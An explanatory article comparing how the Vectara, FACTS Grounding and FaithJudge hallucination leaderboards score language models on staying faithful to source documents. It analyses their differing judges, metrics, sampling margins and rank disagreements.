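# Why public grounded-hallucination leaderboards rank the same language models differently

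## What is a grounding leaderboard, and how does each one produce its number?

A grounding leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by how closely their answers keep to a document. The operator gives every model the same documents and the same requests, usually to summarize a document or answer a question about it. An automated system then checks each answer for claims that the document does not support. The model's score is the share of answers that pass or the share that fail.

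This ability matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a collection of texts (a company's contracts, say, or a hospital's guidelines), passes the relevant passages to a language model and instructs the model to answer from them. This is meant to tie the answer to a text that people trust. However, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still add details that the passages lack, misrepresent the passages or contradict them.

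Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection tools to businesses, has run a hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Google DeepMind launched the other well-known leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, in December 2024. The two rank the same models differently. They also use quite different tests, which is easy to miss when people share only a model's name and percentage.

### What counts as a grounded hallucination

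Suppose a ferry company publishes this notice: "The ferry to Rathlin Island leaves Ballycastle at 10:00 and 16:00. Dogs travel free." A language model summarizes it as "Ferries to Rathlin leave Ballycastle, in County Antrim, at 10:00 and 16:00, and dogs travel free." Ballycastle is in County Antrim, but the model added that fact from outside the notice, which counts as an error on a grounding leaderboard.

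A grounded hallucination is a claim in a model's answer that the supplied document, called the source document, contradicts or does not support, whether or not the claim is true in the world. The county in the summary is an unsupported claim. If the summary had also put the second sailing at 17:00, that claim would have contradicted the source document.

Under this definition, if the ferry company had misprinted a sailing time, a summary that copied the misprint would be fully grounded, while one that corrected it would not. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, where they want answers to draw only on the source document, even if outside knowledge conflicts with it. One practical reason to be this strict is that someone who relies on a RAG system can check a claim against the document, but has no quick way to tell a correct addition from an invented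 one.

One of the prompts Jacovi and colleagues wrote for their automated judges includes a worked example. In the source document, apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are green" is contradictory. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the document contains no prices. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support because it makes no factual claim.

Grounding leaderboards do not measure errors of memory, such as giving the wrong year for a battle when no document is supplied. Google's researchers test recall as well as grounding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes their recall test, FACTS Parametric, in which a model must answer short factual questions without a document or a search tool, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on this test, 57.1%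 to 30.7%, but lower on grounding, 36.2% to 69.9%.

### From document to score

The boards share a basic pipeline. The operator collects source documents and writes a task prompt, the instructions for the tested model. The model produces an answer. An automated judge then receives the answer and the source document and decides whether the answer is grounded. The operator combines the verdicts into one figure.

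In the ferry example, the task prompt might be "Summarize this notice using only its text." The answer is the sentence that mentions County Antrim, and a strict judge fails it. If the model passed on 90 of 100 notices, one leaderboard might show 90% and another 10%, depending on whether the operator counts passes or failures.

Tamber and colleagues call human annotation the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. By 2025 Vectara's board had covered more than 130 models at about 1,000 summaries each, so people would have had to check some 130,000 summaries against their articles. Operators therefore use either a small classifier trained for this one job or a general-purpose language model with a judge prompt (the instructions for judging), though both make mistakes.

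Each leaderboard described below bases its headline figure on one verdict per answer, so an answer with one false claim counts against the model as much as an answer with ten.

### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara (2023) opened the board's public repository on 31 October 2023. The only task in the original test was to summarize each of about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the *Daily Mail*. The articles were short, with a median of about 217 words and a quarter at roughly 42 words or fewer, according to Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara.

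Two years later Vectara replaced the whole set, though the task is still only summarization. The website AI CERTs dates the new set to 19 November 2025. Vectara says models had bunched together at the top of the old board, so it no longer separated them well. The new set has over 7,700 articles from fields that include law, medicine, finance and technology. The longest run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Google DeepMind equates with roughly 20,000 words. One percentage point now represents about 77 summaries, up from about ten.

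Every tested model receives the same prompt to write a concise, factual summary that uses only information in the passage and makes no inferences. The summary must keep the passage's tone, be no longer than 20% of the passage, and have no preamble. The prompt also supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it cannot summarize the text.

The judge is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a trained classifier that takes an article and a summary and returns a consistency score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. A summary that scores 0.49 therefore counts against a model as much as one that scores 0.02, while one that scores 0.51 does not count against it at all.

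The headline figure is the hallucination rate, and lower is better:

hallucination rate = summaries that score below 0.5 ÷ all summaries that the model produced

Vectara excludes refusals from both the numerator and the denominator. It separately reports the answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarized, and the average length of each model's summaries.

The judge has also changed. The board began with HHEM-1.0. In April 2024 Vectara announced HHEM-2.0, which could handle longer texts and more languages. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* later introduced a new leaderboard and a version of the classifier that anyone can download. As of 12 August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1 on the old articles. For the new articles, Vectara uses its commercial HHEM. DEV.co, a secondary source, identifies that version as HHEM-2.3 and dates the board's last update to May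 2026.

At least three combinations of judge and articles have therefore produced a "Vectara hallucination rate": HHEM-1.0 with the old articles, HHEM-2.1 with the old articles, and the commercial HHEM with the new ones. Vectara reports much higher rates for the leading models on the new articles, which it expected because the articles are longer and harder. In the launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. If a model's rate rose between early and late 2025, the harder test may be the only reason.

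### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind and Google Research built their board around a wider range of requests. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the post that launched the board on 17 December, describes 1,719 examples, each with a source document, a user request and a system instruction that restricts the model to the document. People wrote the requests, which call for long answers that find facts, summarize, explain a term, compare concepts or set out pros and cons. One example pairs a text on American marijuana law with a question about what the first circuit concluded. Another asks for tips from a guide to saving money at college.

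The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, the same limit as on Vectara's new board, but most are much shorter. Jacovi and colleagues report a mean of 2,500 tokens. The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that required creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge, so a failed answer is more likely to reflect poor grounding than poor reasoning.

Google published 860 of the examples and kept the other 859 private. A developer could train a model on the public examples, deliberately or by accident, but not on the private ones. The score is an average over both sets.

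Language-model judges assess each response in two phases. In one, they decide whether it addresses the user's request. A response that does not is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, however faithful it may be to the document. In the other, they decide whether the response is grounded, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. They check claims against the user's request as well as the document, so a detail that the user supplied does not count as an invention. Google DeepMind's post puts the eligibility check first, whereas the paper describes computing a grounding score first and then adjusting it for eligibility. In either order, a response has to pass both checks.

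Version 1 used three judges: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues chose a panel because language models tend to rate their own answers too generously, and all three judges were also among the tested models. The grounding score was the average of the percentages of responses that each judge rated accurate. The eligibility rule was more lenient, since a response failed only if all three judges rejected it.

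The three judges gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, the top model in the first table, 86.4%, 77.4% and 84.8% on the public examples, and 89.3%, 77.2% and 86.3% on the private ones. The mean of these six scores is 83.6%, which is the model's factuality score on the leaderboard. Higher is better, the opposite of Vectara's convention. The score is a share of whole responses, not of sentences.

Version 2 came out on 9 December 2025. Cheng and colleagues state that it uses the same documents and requests as version 1, although Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) introduces it as "an extended benchmark". The published counts support Cheng and colleagues' statement. The suite has 3,513 public examples, and subtracting the public examples in its three other tests leaves 860 for grounding.

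The new version replaced the original three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and used a slightly different judge prompt. The best grounding score in the new results was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, well below the 83.6% that led the first table. Stricter judging is the more likely explanation for the drop, since the test questions were the same and the tested models were newer. Scores from the two versions should therefore not be compared directly.

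The suite also introduced the "FACTS Score", which is easy to confuse with the grounding score. It is the average of four tests, which cover grounding, recall, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro led the December 2025 table with a FACTS Score of 68.8%, but its grounding score of 69.0% was five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions and benchmarks, now holds the private examples, runs the tests and publishes the results.

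### FaithJudge and Galileo's index

Vectara developed a second board with the University of Waterloo. Tamber and colleagues had found only modest agreement between human annotators and automated judges, including HHEM, so they developed FaithJudge, which gives a language-model judge some human help. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), whose public repository dates from April 2025, covers summarization, question answering and a data-to-text task in which the model writes an overview of a business from structured data.

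The source documents come from two existing human-annotated collections. FaithBench contains 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models and annotations marking the hallucinations in them. RAGTruth covers all three tasks and has annotated answers from six models.

When a new model summarizes a FaithBench article, the judge receives the article, the new summary, and the older summaries of the same article with the annotators' marks and labels. The older summaries give the judge examples of earlier mistakes in summarizing that article. The judge then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the new summary. The standard judge is OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, and Tamber and colleagues use only one judge to keep costs down. The method works only on documents that already have annotated answers, so someone has to annotate a set of answers to a new document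 before it can be added.

The headline figure is again a hallucination rate, so lower is better. It pools results from 72 FaithBench articles and, from RAGTruth, 150 articles, 139 questions and 150 business records. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 18, 14, 1 and 6 of these respectively, which is 39 of 511 answers, or 7.63%. Its failure rate varied widely across the four groups, from a quarter of the FaithBench articles to fewer than one in a hundred of the questions. Answers that the judge flags as invalid, such as those that do not meaningfully summarize the article, count as hallucinated.

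Galileo, another company, publishes a Hallucination Index that dates from 2023. According to Tamber and colleagues, it relies on GPT-4o as its only judge.

### The boards side by side

| | Vectara's hallucination leaderboard | FACTS Grounding | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarization | Long answers to varied requests, including summaries | Summarization, question answering, data-to-text |
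| Source documents | Over 7,700 articles, up to 32,000 tokens; private | 1,719 documents with requests, up to 32,000 tokens; 860 public, 859 private | 511 sources from FaithBench and RAGTruth |
| Judge | HHEM, a trained classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | o3-mini-high, with human-annotated answers to the same source |
| Unit scored | Whole summary | Whole response | Whole response |
| Refusal rule | Refusals do not count; separate answer rate | Ineligible responses count as inaccurate | Invalid responses count as hallucinated |
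| Headline figure | Hallucination rate; lower is better | Factuality score; higher is better | Hallucination rate; lower is better |
| Current version | New articles since November 2025; last known update May 2026 | Version 2, December 2025 | No version number; public since 2025 |

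## How far do the rankings disagree?

Gemini 3 Pro had a 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's new articles and was not among the 25 models with the lowest rates. About three weeks later, Cheng and colleagues reported 15 scores on FACTS Grounding v2, and Gemini 3 Pro's 69.0% was the fourth best.

"Fourth" and "outside the top 25" are not directly comparable, though, because Vectara tested many more models, including some from companies such as Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM. All 15 models in the FACTS table come from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Many of the models ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's board may be missing from FACTS, and only models that both boards tested can show whether the boards disagree.

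### The same models on three boards

The Vectara rates below come from Vectara's launch announcement, which gives some models' rates only as "above 10%". The FaithJudge rates come from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which lists selected models. A dash means no rate is quoted for that model from that column's source.

| Model | Vectara hallucination rate, November 2025 (lower is better) | FACTS Grounding v2 score, December 2025 (higher is better) | FaithJudge hallucination rate, 2025 (lower is better) |
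|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 6.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 69.9% ± 2.1 | 6.26% |
| GPT-5 | above 10% | 69.6% ± 2.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% ± 2.1 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 61.8% ± 2.3 | – |
| Grok 4 | above 10% | 54.7% ± 2.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 45.6% ± 2.3 | 11.94% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all have hallucination rates above 10% in Vectara's announcement, which makes them look similar. Their FACTS scores range from 69.6% down to 54.7%, with two strong models, one in the middle and one well behind.

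Models need to be matched carefully across leaderboards because versions with similar names can score very differently. On FACTS, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%. Preview versions can also differ from final ones. The early Gemini 2.5 Pro on FaithJudge failed on 39 of 511 answers, while the version on the poster failed on 34. The settings used to run a model may also differ. Google ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Vectara calls it a thinking model in its announcement but doesn't give the exact setting.

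Both boards also keep adding models, so rankings go out of date quickly. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the FACTS Grounding board with 76.17% by March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore lose first place even if its own score stayed the same.

### Why 100 minus a FACTS score is not a Vectara rate

The FACTS score and the Vectara rate count different things, so subtracting the FACTS score from 100 does not put the two boards on one scale. For Gemini 3 Pro, the subtraction gives 31.0%, more than twice its Vectara rate of 13.6%. The two figures would differ even if both boards used the same documents and the same judge.

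Suppose a model receives 100 documents, refuses to answer on 10 of them, and includes a grounded hallucination in 9 of its 90 answers. Vectara leaves out the refusals and reports a hallucination rate of 9 ÷ 90, or 10%. If the refusals do not address the request, FACTS counts them as inaccurate too, so the same responses score 81%, which means 19% are inaccurate.

The boards also use different documents, requests and judges, so no fixed correction would turn one figure into the other. Comparing the rankings avoids this problem because it requires only each board's ordering of its own models from best to worst.

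### Counting inversions

An inversion is a pair of models that appear in opposite order in two rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash form an inversion because Pro scores higher on FACTS (74.2% against 69.9%), while Flash has the lower hallucination rate on FaithJudge (6.26% against 6.65%).

Kendall's tau turns the count into a single number. It compares every possible pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − inversions) ÷ all pairs

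A tau of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the exact reverse of the other. At 0, the rankings agree on half the pairs and disagree on the other half. (This simple version assumes that no two models tie.)

FACTS and FaithJudge share three models in the table: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Both boards rank each Gemini model above GPT-4.1, but they rank the two Gemini models in opposite orders. The boards therefore agree on two of the three pairs, and tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. With only three models, tau is very coarse, since swapping the two Gemini models on either board would raise it to 1.

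The same calculation isn't possible for Vectara's board, because its announcement gives the rates for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 only as "above 10%". That could mean 11% or 15%, so these three models and Gemini 3 Pro could be in any order and still fit the rates in the table.

In the published results, Vectara and the older version of FACTS rank Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in opposite orders. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview at 87.8% on FACTS Grounding and Flash-Lite at 84.1%. On Vectara's new board, Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, so it ranked ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

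### What GPT-4.1 would add

The rankings could disagree much more about GPT-4.1. Second-hand listings of Vectara's new board give GPT-4.1 a hallucination rate of 5.6% and Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 11.8%. Both figures need checking against Vectara's own table before anyone relies on them. The calculation below assumes they are right.

Adding GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 makes six models and 15 pairs. GPT-4.1 has the lowest FACTS score of the six but would have the best Vectara hallucination rate, since the other five are all above 10%. That produces five inversions, one with each of the other models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro make a sixth. Claude Opus 4.1 has a lower FACTS score (54.8% against 69.0%) but would have a better Vectara rate (11.8% against 13.6%).

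There must also be a seventh inversion, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact Vectara rate is missing from the calculation. On FACTS, Sonnet 4.5 falls between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. For Vectara to agree with FACTS on how Sonnet 4.5 compares with both models, Sonnet 4.5 would need a rate both above 13.6% and below 11.8%, which is impossible. At least one of the two pairs is therefore inverted.

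At least seven of the 15 pairs would then be inversions, and at most eight would be in the same order. The highest possible tau is (8 − 7) ÷ 15, or about 0.07. The lowest is −1, because the known rates would also fit a complete reversal. Even at the highest tau, the FACTS order of two of these models would predict their Vectara order only slightly better than chance.

This result would apply only to these six models. Vectara's announcement singled out several well-known reasoning models because their rates were high, so the sample is not typical. The tau across all models that appear on both boards could be noticeably higher.

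### Could chance explain the gaps?

Each board tests models on a limited set of documents. If Vectara had chosen a different 7,700 articles of the same kind, every model's rate would have come out slightly higher or lower. This is sampling error. For a board that gives each answer a pass or a fail, the usual 95% margin is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of answers that fail (or pass) and n is the number of answers. For Gemini 3 Pro on Vectara's new set, p is 0.136 and n is at most 7,731, the number of articles in the set. The margin is about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 12.8% to 14.4%.

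| Board | Number of items | Example result | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old articles | about 1,000 | 2% | ±0.9 |
| Vectara, new articles | 7,731 | 3.3% | ±0.4 |
| Vectara, new articles | 7,731 | 13.6% | ±0.8 |
| FACTS Grounding v2 | 1,719 | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| FaithJudge | 511 | 6.65% | ±2.2 |

Cheng and colleagues published the FACTS margin, and the others are calculated from the formula. Most of their published margins are between 2.0 and 2.4 points, but those for Claude Opus 4.5 (3.3 points) and o4-mini (3.0 points) are wider. The formula gives similar margins for about 860 answers, which suggests that these two scores are based on only half of the examples.

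The margin for the gap between two models is larger than either model's own margin because both scores are uncertain. A reasonable estimate is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. On FACTS, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash have margins of 2.0 and 2.1 points, which combine to 2.9. Their scores differ by 4.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimate is somewhat cautious because the models answered the same requests, and a hard document tends to lower both scores, which makes the gap steadier than either score.

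On FaithJudge, the same two models are only 0.39 points apart, with a combined margin of error of about 3 points. Flash failed on 32 of 511 answers and Pro on 34. That difference is far too small to show that Flash is better, so the results don't establish that FACTS and FaithJudge rank the two models in opposite orders. GPT-4.1 failed on 61 answers, and chance would not readily explain its gap from either Gemini model.

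The leading models on Vectara's old board were also too close together to rank reliably. In the table of 12 August 2025, their hallucination rates ranged from roughly 0.6% to 1.1%, or from six to 11 flagged summaries on about 1,000 articles. The margin of error on the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so the order of the leading models was largely luck. Comparing that order with any other board's would show some pairs of models reversed even if both boards measured exactly the same ability.

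The newer tables separate models much better. The 15 models in the FACTS table form 105 pairs, and in 95 of them the gap is larger than the combined margin. The other ten include all three pairings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores are within one point of one another. Their order therefore means little, and so does an inversion that involves only those three. With 105 comparisons, a few of the larger gaps could also be due to chance, but the broad order is not.

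### Which inversions survive

If the second-hand rates are correct, all five of GPT-4.1's inversions are well outside the margins of error. On FACTS, the closest of the other models, Grok 4, is 9.1 points ahead of GPT-4.1, against a combined margin of about 3.3. On Vectara's board, GPT-4.1's rate of 5.6% would have a margin of 0.5 points, and every other model in the group is at least 4.4 points worse, a gap too large for any plausible change in the choice of articles to close.

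The inversion between Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro is smaller but would also hold. The two models are 14.2 points apart on FACTS and would be 1.8 points apart on Vectara, with a combined margin of about 1.1. Whether the seventh inversion holds depends on Claude Sonnet 4.5's exact rate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's board is harder to judge. Pro's hallucination rate would have to be about 3.9% or higher for the lead to be unlikely to be due to chance. The opposite ranking on the older version of FACTS is probably real, because Pro Preview led by 3.7 points and the formula gives a combined margin of error of about 2.3.

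Sampling error, however, covers only the choice of documents. If a judge wrongly fails a certain style of answer, it will do so on 70,000 articles just as it does on 7,000, and a larger test will only measure the biased score more precisely. An inversion too large for sampling error needs an explanation other than luck, but it does not show which board is right.

### Where the boards agree

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does well on both boards, even though it and Pro swap order between them. It came first at Vectara and third among the 13 models that LLM Stats lists for FACTS Grounding. Grok 4 isn't near the top of either board, with a hallucination rate above 10% at Vectara and tenth place out of 15 on FACTS.

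In a clearer example, FACTS and FaithJudge both put Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash well ahead of GPT-4.1, and the gaps on both boards are large enough that chance is an unlikely cause. If the second-hand figure for GPT-4.1 on Vectara's main board is right, FaithJudge also gives the model about twice the hallucination rate that Vectara does (11.94% against 5.6%).

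## How does the choice of judge change scores and order?

The choice of judge is an obvious possible cause of the largest rank inversions, which sampling error can't explain. Vectara uses a small trained classifier and FACTS Grounding uses two large language models, so the same answer could pass on one leaderboard and fail on the other.

The cleanest way to measure the judge's effect is to have several judges score the same answers, as researchers have done for both FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge. In the FACTS test, the choice of judge changed one model's score by 22 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

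### How HHEM reaches a verdict

HHEM gives each summary a consistency score without explaining it or identifying the claim that lowered it. Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but Tamber and colleagues report that the training data for HHEM-2.1-Open, the version anyone can download, included part of the human-annotated RAGTruth collection. This version has 110 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so it can run on an ordinary desktop computer.

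An example from Vectara shows how much a score can depend on the judge's version. The source passage describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* but doesn't mention who directed or wrote it, while the summary names a director and two writers. HHEM-1.0-Open gave this summary 0.9788, close to a perfect score, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.2576. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first version passes the summary and the second flags it.

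Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.1-Open with HHEM-2.3, the commercial version that the leaderboard used when Vectara wrote the post. The open version is based on T5, a Google model trained mainly on short texts. HHEM-2.3 uses a more advanced base model that can handle much longer documents. Vectara tested both on RAGTruth's news summaries, grouped by the length of the source article. HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries in every group, while the open version never caught more than 37.7%.

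The two versions also differ in how much the cut-off matters. HHEM-2.3 gave at least half of the hallucinated summaries in each group a score of 0.063 or lower, so a cut-off of 0.3 would still catch those. The open version's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, so Vectara would have to raise the cut-off to at least that level to catch half of them, and would then flag more sound summaries too.

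Vectara sells the commercial version and ran this test itself, so the size of the advantage calls for some caution. Vectara attributes the higher hallucination rates on its new board to the articles, but the board also switched from the open version of HHEM to the commercial one. A judge that misses fewer hallucinations would also raise the rates, and the published results don't separate the two causes.

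### How a prompted language model reaches a verdict

In version 1 of FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues prompted two of their judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to label each sentence of the response and give a reason for the label. For sentences labeled supported or contradictory, the judge also had to quote the relevant part of the document. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a different prompt, which had worked better for it in testing.

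These written reasons show why an answer failed, which HHEM's score does not, but a prompted judge is slower. Vectara reports that RAGAS, which uses a language model to check an answer's claims, could take 35 seconds with GPT-4 on a 4,096-token document. HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

A prompted judge may also change without the operator's knowledge. Vectara tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as judges with the same prompt template as an earlier study but got very different results. The values for precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags) had nearly swapped. Vectara suspects, but did not confirm, that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. A downloaded classifier stays the same until someone replaces it, but Vectara has replaced its own judge several times.

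### From a judge's mistakes to a model's score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can pass an ungrounded answer or flag a grounded one. Three quantities determine the share of a model's answers that the judge flags:

- p is the share of the model's answers that are truly ungrounded.
- a is the share of those ungrounded answers that the judge passes.
- b is the share of the grounded answers that the judge flags.

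The judge catches 1 − a of the ungrounded answers, which contributes p(1 − a) to the total. It also wrongly flags b of the grounded answers, which contributes (1 − p)b. Therefore:

flagged share = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Vectara's board reports the share of responses that its judge flags as the hallucination rate, while FACTS Grounding subtracts the share that each judge flags from 100% to get that judge's score before the eligibility check.

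Jacovi and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on about 400 answers that people had already labelled. The table shows the error rates of the three judges with their chosen prompts. The last two columns are calculated from those rates using the formula.

| Judge in FACTS v1 | a: ungrounded answers passed | b: grounded answers flagged | Flagged share if p = 15% | Gap the judge reports when two models truly differ by 10 points |
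|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 11% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 25% | 5.1 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 18% | 4.4 points |

If GPT-4o judges 1,000 answers, of which 150 are ungrounded, it catches about 102 of the 150. It also wrongly flags about 146 of the 850 grounded answers, so about 59% of the answers it flags are grounded. A model that gave these 1,000 answers would score about 75% with GPT-4o as the judge and 89% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

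Gemini 1.5 Pro's figure of 11% is closer to the true 15%, but this judge misses more than half of the ungrounded answers, and its false alarms partly make up for them. The two kinds of mistake cancel exactly when the true rate of ungrounded answers, p, equals b ÷ (a + b), where a is the share of ungrounded answers the judge misses and b is the share of grounded answers it wrongly flags. That rate is about 8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% for GPT-4o. A judge makes a model look worse than it is when the model's true rate is below this point, and better when it is above.

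Two judges can therefore report almost the same hallucination rate despite having very different error rates. Vectara's results on summaries of short meeting transcripts imply that HHEM-2.1-Open passes about 66% of hallucinated summaries and flags 8% of faithful ones, while the commercial HHEM-2.3 passes about 41% and flags 3%. If 15% of a model's summaries were hallucinated, HHEM-2.1-Open would report a rate of 11.7% and HHEM-2.3 would report 11.1%, even though HHEM-2.3 is clearly the better judge.

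The error rates for the FACTS judges are uncertain. Jacovi and colleagues' percentages imply that only about 62 of the labelled answers were ungrounded, so each value of a has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The values of b are more certain because they come from many more answers.

### When a judge can change the order

Multiplying out the formula gives another version of it:

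flagged share = b + p(1 − a − b)

Suppose a judge misses a fraction *a* of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags a fraction *b* of grounded ones, and both rates are the same for every tested model. Each model's flagged share is then *b* plus (1 − *a* − *b*) times its true share of ungrounded answers, so the differences between models all shrink by the same factor. A model with a larger share of ungrounded answers still has the higher flagged share as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, which is true of any judge that flags ungrounded answers more often than grounded ones.

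Under this assumption, all three judges in the table would rank the models in the same order, even though their scores differ. Each judge would affect the ranking only indirectly, by shrinking the real gaps between models, which makes chance more likely to reverse the order of models that are close together.

The order can change for other reasons only if a judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others, but a small difference can be enough. Suppose model A has a true ungrounded rate of 10% and model B has 15%. With the error rates in the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro would flag 9.1% of A's answers and 11.0% of B's. If it wrongly flagged 7.5% of A's grounded answers instead of 5.2%, perhaps because A phrases things unusually, A's flagged share would rise to 11.1%. B would then rank ahead of A, even though it has 1.5 times as many ungrounded answers.

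### Three judges on the same answers

Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's scores separately, which lets us test this assumption. The table below gives the scores before the eligibility check, so they reflect only the grounding verdicts. Each figure is the mean of the scores on the public and private examples.

| Tested model | Judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average |
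|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.1% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 90.1% | 79.4% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 83.0% | 64.9% | 78.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9% | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| o1-mini | 73.0% | 50.8% | 63.9% | 62.5% |
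| o1-preview | 69.6% | 51.7% | 65.2% | 62.1% |

The scores depend heavily on the judge. OpenAI's o1-mini scores 73.0% when Gemini 1.5 Pro judges its answers and 50.8% when GPT-4o judges the same answers. Across all nine models, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 16.2% of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5% and GPT-4o 31.9%.

If the true ungrounded rate were 28% for all three judges, the formula would predict flagged shares of 16.0%, 23.5% and 31.3%, which are close to these averages. The values of a are too uncertain to establish 28% as the real rate, but differences in overall strictness can account for most of the gap between the judges.

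The order barely moves. Nine models form 36 pairs, and all three judges agree on the order of 32 of them. The other four pairs are:

- Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o
- o1-mini and o1-preview

Kendall's tau is 0.89 between Gemini 1.5 Pro's order and GPT-4o's, and 0.83 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's order and either of the others. Whenever two judges order a pair of models differently, at least one judge's gap between the models is small enough to be due to chance. For example, GPT-4o scores its own answers only 0.5 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

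Jacovi and colleagues also merged six rankings, one for each judge on each half of the examples, using a voting method that compares models pair by pair. The merged ranking matched the order of the final scores exactly.

Swapping one prompted judge for another had a much smaller effect than GPT-4.1's inversion would represent if the second-hand Vectara figures are right, so the judge is unlikely to be the sole cause of inversions that large. However, all three judges were large language models with similar instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. A classifier such as HHEM could differ from them more than they differ from one another.

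### Do judges favour their own models?

A judge can treat models unequally by scoring its own model's answers higher than other judges do, a tendency called self-preference. Vectara warns of an "echo chamber" effect when one language model assesses the output of a similar one. HHEM avoids the most direct form of this problem because it doesn't write summaries and so is never one of the tested models.

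Jacovi and colleagues found that judge models scored their own answers higher by an average of 3.23%. This is small compared with the differences in strictness between judges, but strictness affects every model's score, while self-preference raises only the judge's own. In the table above, six of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the average column are smaller than 3.23 points.

GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.5 points when GPT-4o is the judge, but Claude leads by almost seven points when Claude is the judge. Claude leads by about one point when the judge is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not one of the two models being compared.

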